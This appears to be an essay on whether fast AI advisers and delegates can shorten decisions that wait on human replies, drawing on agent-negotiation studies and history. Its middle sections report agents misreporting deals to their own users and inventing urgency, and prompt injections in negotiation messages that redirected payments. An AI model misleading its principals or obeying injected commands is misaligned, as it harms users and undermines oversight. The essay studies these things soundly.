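| 4 | 780 | 2,340 | 23 days | 41% |

During a seven-day wait, an AI at one hundred times human speed could prepare three rounds ahead but not four. At ten thousand times human speed it could prepare six, but the chance that all six replies would be among those it expected is only 26%.

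The adviser seldom needs to look three rounds ahead to save time. When the first reply arrives, the adviser can discard the paths that did not happen and prepare the next five answers from there. Looking further ahead is useful mainly for choosing the present offer, because it shows where each reply might lead, as in chess.

Preparing answers one round ahead can shorten the talks if the director also approves them in advance. Without her advance approval, it saves a fast adviser only 43 minutes of thinking per round. If she reads the five drafts while the company is considering its reply, her two days of review overlap with the company's five days, and the port can answer at once 80% of the time. Over the eleven replies that need an answer, this cuts the talks from 84 days to about 66. A human adviser could not finish the drafts in time, since all five would take 15 days and the company replies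 in five.

The director has to read five drafts to use one, and as the earlier arithmetic showed, extra reading quickly lengthens her queue. If one reply is much more likely than the others, she could read only the draft for that reply, or approve limits that cover most of the five at once.

Governments and armies have long made contingency plans, such as the US Treasury's "Break the Glass", so that they can act quickly. The response to a shoplifter in the guide to Bostrom's book is quick for the same reason. A fast adviser would make such planning practical for ordinary business. The plans wouldn't cover a reply that nobody listed, such as news that a rival is buying the shipping company. The port's staff would also have to notice that the reply is new, and with five approved letters ready, they may be tempted to treat it as one of the five replies they planned for.

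### AI agents that start on a guess

Computer scientists have built a similar method into AI agents. An agent that books travel or searches the web spends much of its time waiting for its own model to produce the next step or for a website to respond. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had a faster model guess the next action and start it early, keeping the result only if the guess proved right. In tests on games, online shopping and web search, the guesses were right up to 55% of the time, and the method cut waiting by up to 20%.

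*Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes an agent that also predicts the responses it is waiting for. While a website is still responding, the agent starts its next stretch of reasoning from the predicted response. If the prediction is right, the agent saves up to the full time of that reasoning. The website does not respond any sooner, so the port's adviser would save at most its 43 minutes of reasoning.

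Both methods are safe because the agent can throw away a wrong guess. *Speculate with Memory* lets the agent start early only on actions that read information, such as opening a page or querying a database, and excludes actions it cannot undo. The port could follow the same rule by commissioning a survey of the terminal on the guess that the company will ask for one, at the risk of wasting the fee. Sending a letter that answers an objection the company has not yet raised is riskier, since it may prompt the company to raise it.

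### Rehearsing on simulated people

The 80% in the example is an assumption, and an adviser might try to raise it by simulating the people who will reply. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to build an AI simulation, often called a *digital twin*, of each person. They then compared how the twins and the people answered a well-known social survey. Because people do not always give the same answer when asked again, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers. The twins scored about 85% on that measure.

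Later researchers collected more than 500 answers per person for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), its basic twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, such as a change in wording that leads people to choose differently. Such effects matter most to an adviser, which needs to predict what a different offer or message would change.

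*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports the least encouraging result. It compared twins with their real counterparts in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring software and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so a twin's answer typically accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information.

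High accuracy and weak correlation can occur together. If 70% of people would accept a proposal, a simulation that predicts yes for everybody is right 70% of the time but doesn't identify who will refuse. That may be enough for a campaign choosing between two leaflets for 100,000 voters, provided the simulation gets the overall share right. A minister who is one vote short needs to know which of three particular legislators will refuse, and the evidence suggests a simulation would help her little more than a general guess.

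Even for large audiences, a digital twin's accuracy on old questions does not show how many fewer real people a campaign can survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that most tests of twins leave this open, because they check whether a twin can reproduce answers that researchers already have.

A counterpart in a negotiation is also harder to simulate than a survey volunteer. The volunteers in these studies gave hours of answers and had no reason to mislead anyone. The shipping company's managers would not sit for an interview with the port's adviser, and their public statements are partly meant to convince the port that they can walk away. A simulation trained on those statements may reproduce the company's bluff, even if the adviser runs it 700 times in a week.

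## When AI agents answer on behalf of people

The port's adviser has to wait for the shipping company's replies because people at the company write them. If the company and the port each authorized an AI delegate to bargain within set limits, the delegates could exchange offers in seconds. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the premise that nobody can do without other people's replies.

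### What still waits for people

Suppose the port's director and her board spend ten days agreeing on their delegate's limits, such as the lowest rent and the longest lease, while the company does the same on its side. The delegates then settle the lease in twelve one-minute rounds, and managers on both sides take two days to confirm it. The process takes 12 days instead of 120. If each side had a 25% chance of rejecting each draft and sending the delegates back to bargain, it would take about 13.6 days on average.

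When AI delegates bargain with each other, the number of rounds hardly matters any more, because a hundred rounds would add less than two hours. The remaining waits come once per deal, before and after the bargaining, and faster delegates would not shorten them.

Setting the limits may be the hardest part, because the director has to decide about trades that nobody has proposed yet. She may not know whether she would accept a shorter lease in return for a new crane until the company offers that trade. Once both sides have confirmed a deal, people still have to move the cranes and reroute the ships.

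Someone must also be legally responsible for the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 American states have adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. Unless another law required an official's signature, a lease that the delegates agreed to could therefore bind the port. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

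### A market where agents do the buying and selling

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others answered for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay. A business's agent could reply and send a proposal with items and prices. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

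Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who bought them for $18 from a suitable restaurant scored 40 − 18 = 22, while one who paid $15 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scored −15.

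The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the software gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly reached the highest possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a shopper who chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the features.

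Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Shopping agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was buying from contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

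If the three competing businesses were identical here, as they were in a related test of search order, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why scores dropped with longer lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

If other agents behave this way, a restaurant could gain more customers by answering a second sooner than by improving its food. So agents that answer for customers can remove the delay on the customer's side while making speed matter far more to the restaurants competing for the order.

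### Whether newer models still settle early

The models in that experiment are now at least a year old, and later studies have mixed results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including all the most capable ones, weighed price and quality. However, the agents saw all the hotels at once, so the study tests the effect of list order, not whether an agent would wait for a second offer.

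Even the models that compared the hotels properly chose very differently. Given the same options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. When a traveller doesn't give detailed instructions, the choice of model therefore affects how much they spend.

Agents that sell may settle even faster than those that buy. In *PrefBench* (2026), three models tried to sell to buyers whose top price they did not know. Kimi K2.6 reached a deal in the first round in all 7,500 of its negotiations, Qwen3.6 Plus in 7,489 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 7,408. On average, they made far less profit than a simple rule that conceded gradually. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents that arrange meetings and buy things for a user, likewise found that leading models usually complete the task but often get less for the user than they could. According to an unofficial summary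 on the site traeai, the models accepted the first offer up to 93% of the time.

When AI agents negotiate for both sides, another round takes only seconds, so an agent that settles in the first round may give up money just to save a few seconds.

Not all agents settle at once. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiments, agents that knew the cost of delay took more rounds than theory predicts. Moving first can still matter in longer talks, because the opening offer influences later ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices closely followed the first proposal, even with leading models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market also influenced agents on the opposite side, who were under no pressure to match it. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an October 2026 audit of shopping agents, reports a strong bias towards options that come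 first. None of these studies repeats the test with offers arriving one after another, so the size of the fastest seller's advantage with today's models remains unclear.

### Trials with real goods and large tournaments

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic trial. In December 2025, Claude asked 69 of the company's employees what they wanted to sell and buy, in interviews that usually took less than ten minutes. It then bargained for them in a week-long market on Slack, the company's messaging system. Each participant had $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal once the market opened.

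The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Survey respondents rated the deals as fair on average and were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. People then met to hand over the goods. One participant received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and a quick check with him would probably have prevented the purchase.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Participants seemed not to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, and of the 28 who had Opus in one market and Haiku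 in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Answering faster gave nobody an advantage in this market, because the software called on the agents in random order. The trial therefore suggests that the quality of a delegate's judgement still matters when speed does not. It involved colleagues trading cheap belongings, and Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

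Large tournaments test more strategies but don't involve real goods. In one described in a 2025 paper by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. Some entrants also used methods that would not work on people, such as hiding commands for the other agent in messages.

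Such commands are a reason to limit what a delegate may do alone. In the Magentic experiments, the commands often led shopping agents running GPT-4o or either of two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely.

### The user who has to confirm

One safeguard is to let delegates bargain but require a person to approve the result. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how a user's involvement changes the agent's behaviour. They ran 11,200 negotiations using seven games and eight models. In half of them, both agents started with written information about their users' preferences and worked alone. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by another AI model (GPT-5.6 Terra), who briefed it, could answer its questions and had to consent to the final deal.

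When one side's agent had a user to consult, that side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. The agent opened more aggressively and made five offers instead of about three. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user took part in the first consultation and sent only neutral replies after that, the gain was 7.0%, about half as large. If people respond similarly, a principal can get a good part of the benefit from one careful briefing.

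But the agents also misled the users they worked for. An AI judge, whose labels agreed well with a human's on a sample, found at least one such case in 14.3% of the negotiations that involved a user. Most of these cases were false or incomplete reports about the talks, which occurred in 13.0% of those negotiations. The rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one game, two campers were dividing food, water and firewood. After the other side proposed the same split as the agent, the agent told its user that it would finalise the deal "unless you tell me otherwise in the next 2 minutes". The user approved. The game had no clock, and the two sides had 36 moves left.

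Agents invented this kind of urgency towards their users in only 2.5% of negotiations, and it did not help them get better deals. Pan and colleagues do not know why having a user changes the agents' behaviour. But the example shows how asking users to confirm a deal can put pressure on them. When everything else takes seconds, the user's hesitation is the only long wait left, so an agent that pushes for a quick agreement can only hurry its own user, who depends on it to explain the deal.

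For four of the models, Pan and colleagues also tried leaving out the consent step. The share of negotiations in which the agent misled its user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and the payout gain hardly changed. The share fell partly because an agent that doesn't have to present a deal has fewer chances to misdescribe one. Removing consent would also remove the user's last chance to refuse a bad deal.

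A confirmation screen can expose an agent's false report if its terms come from the record of the talks. In another game, an agent told its user that the other side had offered two hats and a ball, when the offer included only the hats. The software attached the real terms to the request for consent, and the user refused. But correct terms don't expose every falsehood. One user told an agent to counter at $42 before accepting $43. The agent accepted $43 straight away and reported that the other side had held firm. The terms on the screen were correct, so the user agreed without learning that the agent had never offered $42.

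These rates add up over many contracts. Suppose a director confirms 20 contracts a year, and the agent has an independent 14.3% chance of misleading her at least once on each. She then has a 95% chance of being misled on at least one contract that year. With an agent whose rate is 1.6%, the chance is 28%. A real director may be more suspicious than a simulated user, but she also has less time to read.

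### Whether competition pushes people out

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people should keep control of important transactions, but their results also show why this may be expensive. Suppose three similar restaurants compete for 300 orders, all from AI shopping agents, and one owner approves each offer before it goes out, so her offers always arrive last. At the mildest rate in the experiment, she would get about 40 orders instead of 100, and at the more extreme rates almost none. She would soon have a strong reason to let her agent send offers without her approval.

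Her competitors would have the same reason. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment," Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who do not. This can happen even if nobody wants less human involvement. The software company that let more code changes through without human comment is a mild example.

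The pressure to respond quickly depends on whether the other side can go elsewhere. A diner's agent has many restaurants to choose from, but the shipping company may have only one suitable terminal. If the port takes two days to confirm, both sides wait, and the company has little to gain by walking away. The response-time formula for bargaining shares even suggests that a slow approver sometimes gets better terms.

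Where the pressure for speed is strongest, automatic checks may replace human approval, as they have in high-speed stock trading. Nobody approves each order, because the opportunity would vanish first, but people still set limits on the orders and bear the losses from mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. American regulators already required brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above preset limits, and they fined Knight because its checks were inadequate.

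Liability gives a restaurant owner a similar reason to limit her agent. If her agent promises 500 free meals, she may have to provide them or pay compensation. She therefore has a reason to limit the size of each commitment but not to approve every small order, so liability is more likely to lead to spending caps than to human sign-off.

Rules can require a person to decide. The EU's data protection regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions for some contracts and for explicit consent. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company's board must approve a merger. A rule requiring human approval also keeps firms from gaining an advantage by skipping it, provided the rule applies to all competitors. If it binds only firms in one country, they may lose business to firms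 elsewhere.

Such a rule can still fail in practice. A manager who must confirm 200 deals a day will probably approve most of them unread, so the rule would provide a signature and a person to blame but little checking.

Market rules can reduce the reward for speed. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that stock exchanges collect orders and match them at short, regular intervals, so that arriving a millisecond earlier would give an order no advantage. An online marketplace could similarly hold all offers for an hour before showing them to the shopping agent. This would give the restaurant owner time to check her offer, but it would delay the diner's meal by an hour. Marketplaces that compete on speed may not want to impose that delay, though it would hardly matter to someone booking a contractor.

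### What delegates can settle

A principal can decide whether to keep the final check by comparing the losses it prevents with the cost of waiting for it. Suppose 2% of checks catch a bad deal. If a bad lease would cost the port £2 million, the check saves £40,000 on average. If each day of delay costs £10,000, a two-day check costs £20,000 and is worth doing. For an order of printer paper that costs £5 to return, the check saves an average of 10 pence, which doesn't justify a two-day wait.

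AI agents suit work that is repeated, has a clear price and is easy to reverse. Repetition helps because a hundred small orders can show the person or organization an agent acts for whether it makes good choices. Retailers' pricing algorithms already work under these conditions.

| Work | How often it recurs | Can the principal undo it? | What delegates could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering office supplies | Weekly | Usually, by returning the goods | Nearly everything except delivery |
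| Booking hotels | Often | Often, until the cancellation date | Nearly everything |
| Leasing a port terminal | Every few decades | Only at great cost | The bargaining rounds |
| Forming a coalition of towns | Rarely | Hardly, once building starts | Finding terms to put to the councils |
| Passing a law | Rarely twice the same | Only with another law | Drafting and comparing versions |

Alliances are hard to delegate because a promise is only reliable if the people who have to keep it support it. Suppose five towns that want a flood barrier each appoint an AI delegate. Each council needs a week to vote on its delegate's limits, and another week to approve the text the delegates agree on. This takes 14 days if no council objects, compared with about 21 when a fast adviser drafts texts and the councils answer them together. The delegates save that week by finding acceptable terms on the first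 attempt. However, they cannot show one town that another will pay for upkeep next year.

Legislation is even harder to speed up this way, because delegates that agreed in seconds would leave no time for the objections that pauses in the process are meant to allow. Legislators are also reluctant to give up control of their votes. During the pandemic, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through a colleague, but the colleague had to follow exact written instructions for each vote. An AI delegate under the same rule could cast the vote a second after the instruction arrived, but would still have to wait for the member to decide.

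## Moves that take effect before the other side can respond

A principal can use AI delegates to shorten the wait for an answer, or try to avoid the wait by making a unilateral move, which takes effect whether or not anyone responds. The other side's slowness then helps the principal, who keeps any gains until someone undoes them. If principals could reach most of their goals this way, human response times would hardly limit a fast adviser, and might even make it more valuable.

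### Which moves need an answer

Most moves have one part that takes effect immediately and another that depends on other people. The clearest unilateral move is a *fait accompli*, in which one side takes the thing in dispute and leaves the other side to decide whether to contest it.

| Move | What happens without an answer | What still depends on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Everyone learns the principal's position, and backing down becomes embarrassing | Whether anyone believes it or acts on it |
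| Fait accompli | Land, money or control changes hands | Whether the loser contests it |
| Lawsuit | The defendant must respond or risk losing by default | The judgment or a settlement |
| Product launch | The product goes on sale | Whether customers buy it and how rivals react |
| Ultimatum | A deadline starts to run | Whether the other side complies |

A lawsuit is hard to classify because the other side can't block it by staying silent, as it could with an offer. In an American federal court, a defendant normally has 21 days to answer after receiving the complaint, and the court can rule against one who doesn't. But the case still moves at the court's pace, so a complaint that an AI drafts in a minute may take two years to produce a judgment.

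A product launch achieves little by itself. The developers who published twice as many apps, for example, did not gain more users. Filing a patent application is closer to a truly unilateral move. Most countries favour the first inventor to file, so an adviser that finishes the application a day before a rival does can win the patent, whatever the rival does next.

The sender of an ultimatum needs a reply but sets the deadline for it. After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to deliver its demands to Serbia, then gave it 48 hours to answer. A fast adviser could have helped either side, but the Serbian ministers needed the help more because they had less time.

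A fait accompli stays in effect until the other side reverses it, so delay harms whoever lost out. An offer, by contrast, leaves the old arrangement in place until the other side accepts.

### What the other side's slowness is worth

Suppose the mayor who wants to share the cost of a new bridge also controls the old one, and starts charging drivers from the neighbouring town a toll that brings in £5,000 a day. The neighbouring council next meets in 30 days, so she collects £150,000 before it can discuss a response.

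Very little of this comes from her adviser's speed. If a human adviser needed a day to plan the toll and an AI needs a minute, the AI adds one day's takings, or £5,000. The other £145,000 comes from the council's calendar, so a mayor with a slow adviser would collect it too.

Faster advice is worth much more when the opportunity is brief. Suppose a storm closes a rival port for five days, and the port authority could attract the diverted ships by publishing a cheap temporary tariff. If a human adviser needs three days to design the tariff and the director needs two to approve it, the port publishes it just as its rival reopens. If an AI designed the tariff almost instantly, the port would have three days to win ships. But if the rival were closed for only two days, even instant advice would come too late, because the director's approval would take both days.

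### Boyd's loop

The best-known argument for acting faster than an opponent comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who had taught fighter pilots. He described a decision as a loop of four steps, usually called the OODA loop after their initials. A pilot observes what is happening, orients himself by fitting it into what he already knows, decides what to do, and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again.

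Boyd expected a side that went through the loop faster to get its moves in first and also to drive its opponent into confusion, then panic and collapse. *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) reproduces Boyd's slides, which advise getting "inside" the opponent's loop, so that he is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Boyd drew on air combat in the Korean War, Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, and Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

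The US Marine Corps adopted much of Boyd's thinking. A footnote in its manual *Warfighting* attributes to Boyd the view that the faster side's advantage grows with every cycle. *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes the footnote to dispute it.

Acting faster does not by itself make the other side fall further behind with each move. Suppose one side acts every day and the other every three days. When the slower side acts on day 3, it relies on what it saw on day 0, so it is three moves behind. It then looks again, and when it acts on day 6 it is still three moves behind. The gap grows only if the slower side becomes so confused that it takes longer to look again or learns less each time. Boyd thought this would happen, especially if the faster moves were also frightening, but his claim is about people under stress and may hold for some opponents and not others.

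Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that acting at the right moment can be better than acting so quickly that one's moves no longer relate to what the opponent is doing. He also doubts that a model of two pilots describes a war, in which many units run their own loops at different speeds. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* acknowledges that other scholars share this doubt, but rejects as exaggerated the charge that Boyd's history was fraudulent.

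Some of Boyd's admirers also think people have oversimplified him. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, points out that Boyd knew making bad decisions quickly was no advantage. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which the side with the slower decision loop keeps the initiative, because it can see how its opponent understands the situation while its own thinking stays hidden. If this is right, a fast adviser that misreads the other side may lose to a slower one that reads it well.

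Boyd's own list of campaigns suggests that such gains can be lost within about a year. Richards reproduces a slide that lists twelve successful blitzkriegs, or fast armoured offensives, and five failures. Four of the five failures came within about a year of a success on the same front. For example, Boyd lists Germany's 1941 attack on Russia as a success and the following winter there as a failure. The Germans moved faster than the Soviet army could respond, but they did not finish the war before that army recovered.

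Confusion is also harmful when a principal needs the other side's consent. A shipping company that can't understand what the port wants will stop signing agreements and call its lawyers. Boyd distinguished the two situations, and Richards sorts Boyd's ideas into those for dealing with opponents and those for dealing with allies and the uncommitted. An adviser could use Boyd's advice on confusing opponents against a rival bidder, but it would be wrong for the flood-barrier towns.

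### How often land grabs succeed

The best evidence on unilateral moves concerns territory, because historians can usually tell who held a piece of land on a given day. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, only 13 public threats persuaded a state to hand over territory. States therefore gained land far more often by seizing it than by demanding it and waiting for an answer.

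The two counts do not give the chance that either method will work, because states choose when to grab land and tend to choose unguarded places. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022), an interview with a US Army officer who drew on Altman's research, reports that most land grabs since 1990 took place where the other side had no garrison. A state that tried to grab land across a defended border would presumably do worse. The 112 cases also include land that a state took and later lost.

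Altman's *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that since 1945 states have more often seized small regions and tried to avoid war, whereas earlier conquerors often started a war to take large ones. Colas reports 65 limited seizures since 1945, compared with four attempts to absorb a whole country by force.

Colas's main example is Russia's seizure of Crimea. Ukraine's president had fled the capital days before soldiers without insignia took over the Crimean parliament on 27 February 2014. Russia annexed the peninsula 19 days later. Colas writes that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, and that there was one casualty. Russia succeeded largely because the Ukrainian government was in no state to respond.

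Faits accomplis also frequently lead to armed conflict, according to the summary of Colas's article, and Altman attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated ones. His 2026 book on the subject covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman wrote that a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli was probably the most likely way for the United States to end up at war with either country.

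Some defence planners use the term more loosely, for any invasion that succeeds before American forces arrive. An article in War on the Rocks objects that conquering a whole country is different from seizing a disputed strip of land, and much rarer. Evidence from small land grabs is therefore of little use for judging an invasion of Taiwan.

### Reversal, retaliation and lost cooperation

In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, before Britain could respond, but held them for only 73 days. Its military government landed troops on 2 April, wrongly expecting that Britain would not fight for islands 8,000 miles away. The first British ships sailed three days later and took weeks to arrive. British forces made the Argentine garrison surrender on 14 June. About 900 people died in the war.

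A fast adviser might have warned the Argentine government that Britain would fight, but only if the adviser judged the British well. Longer thinking may not much improve a forecast about one government.

Other faits accomplis survive a strong response. War on the Rocks mentions the 1956 nationalisation of the Suez Canal, which Egypt's President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced in a speech while his men took over the canal company's offices. Britain, France and Israel attacked about three months later. American pressure then forced them to withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal.

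The slow side can also prepare its response in advance. Altman recommends *tripwires*, small forces that could not stop an attack but whose deaths would bring their country into the war. The American, British and French soldiers in West Berlin served this purpose during the Cold War. With a tripwire, an attacker can no longer count on a long debate in the other capital. Altman adds that deploying one may itself look like a provocation. Retailers also prepare their response in advance, at much lower stakes, when they let software match a competitor's price cut within the hour.

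Retaliation can take a different form from the original move. Colas suggests that a state can "broaden the quarrel", and gives the hypothetical example of the United States cutting visas for Chinese students in response to Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The neighbouring council could similarly respond to the mayor's toll by refusing to pay its share of the new bridge. If that share is worth £1 million to her, her £150,000 is less than her expected loss whenever the chance of a refusal is above 15%.

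Unilateral moves often lead back to negotiation. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. China announced matching ones two days later, and by 11 April both sides had unilaterally raised their tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100%. Lowering them required both governments to agree, which took another month and a meeting in Geneva.

### The principal still has to decide

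When a leader acts unilaterally, her AI adviser doesn't have to wait for the other side to respond, but it still has to wait for her to decide. She has good reason to take her time, because a mistake can be hard to undo. For example, a mayor can't withdraw a toll that has already angered the next town as easily as she could withdraw a letter with an apology.

Leaders who respond slowly also give their own subordinates a chance to act without approval. In September 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed Chinese soldiers and began conquering the region without their government's approval. The cabinet in Tokyo was too late to stop them and eventually accepted the result. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that land grabs since 1945 often stem from officers' career incentives, since officers can gain from being seen to take territory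 even when the land is worth little.

A fast AI adviser could make such moves easier. A colonel who needed a staff of twenty to plan a seizure of power would risk one of them telling the government, but he could plan it alone with an AI. An AI agent with permission to act would raise the same problem if it acted during the two days its principal spent thinking.

### When telegrams outran governments

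Messages between governments have sped up before. In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles describes how the telegraph changed diplomacy in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Messages that had taken weeks by ship arrived within hours, but ministers still needed as long as before to read them, consult each other and agree on a reply.

In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail ship *Trent* and seized two envoys of the rebel Southern states. The news reached London after 19 days and caused an outcry. The British government drafted a harsh demand, which Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened before it left on 1 December. It took 17 days to reach Washington, and the Americans agreed on 26 December to release the envoys.

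The affair lasted 48 days, and messages were at sea for 36 of them. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic had failed in 1858, and a lasting one did not open until 1866. With a working cable, the two governments would have had about 12 days to settle the matter while newspapers on both sides demanded that they stand firm.

In 1914, five great powers were at war twelve days after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia. The telegraph was one cause, because it let governments demand answers within hours from others that had not yet decided what they wanted. Army timetables and alliances also pushed ministers to act early.

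Slow messages could do harm too. In June 1812, the United States declared war on Britain, partly over British restrictions on American trade. Two days earlier, the British government had announced that it would suspend those restrictions, but the news was still crossing the ocean. President James Madison continued the war after he heard it because he had other grievances, so an earlier message might not have prevented the war.

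### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis began with an attempted fait accompli. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, started secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. He planned to announce them in November, when it would be hard to do anything about them. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before they were finished.

President John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October. He and a small group of advisers spent nearly a week debating what to do. They had that time because the Soviets did not know that the missiles had been discovered. Recordings of the meetings show that on the first day Kennedy expected at least to bomb the missile sites. By the time he spoke on television on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", to stop more weapons from reaching Cuba.

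The blockade was a unilateral move, but it left the next decision to Khrushchev, who could turn his ships round without a shot being fired. Kennedy then enforced it slowly. On 25 October he let a Soviet tanker through without a search, partly to give Khrushchev more time.

Messages between Washington and Moscow were slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Another message, broadcast the next morning, added a demand that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and privately agreed to the demand about Turkey. Khrushchev gave his final answer on 28 October over Moscow radio, which was quicker than a telegram.

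The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened in August 1963. The line removed most of the delay in sending messages, but it carried typed text rather than voice, so each side still had time to translate a message properly and think before answering.

The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the meetings, wrote in his memoir that if the participants had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was defending his brother's record, but the recordings of the first day support his claim.

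*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this judgement in its thought experiment about a century of change in ten years, where Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk its captain, who believes war has started, out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The other waits in the Cuban Missile Crisis can be compressed in the same way.

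| Interval | As it happened | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| From Kennedy learning of the missiles to his television speech | 154 hours | 15 hours |
| Delivery of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| From Robert Kennedy's last warning to the Soviet ambassador to Khrushchev's final answer | 13 hours | 80 minutes |
| The whole crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |

A letter that still took 12 hours to arrive would use up more than a third of the shortened crisis, and anyone who slept one night would miss a quarter of it.

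### More options or less time

At a hundred times human speed, an adviser could have done 100 subjective days of work in Robert Kennedy's twenty-four hours. It would probably not have found a better option than the one the president chose, since defence secretary Robert McNamara suggested a blockade on the first evening. Over the following days, the president and his advisers changed their minds about the options they already had. The air force told the president on 21 October that it could not promise to destroy every missile, and others argued that a surprise attack would look like Japan's on Pearl Harbor.

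An adviser could have raised some of these points sooner. It could have estimated within minutes how many missiles would survive a strike, and described what Khrushchev might do next in each case. If that had persuaded the group by the second day, fast advice would have given it much of the benefit of a week's debate. But American files lacked some of the information the group most needed, including the fact that Soviet forces in Cuba already had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Longer thinking could only have suggested that such weapons might be there.

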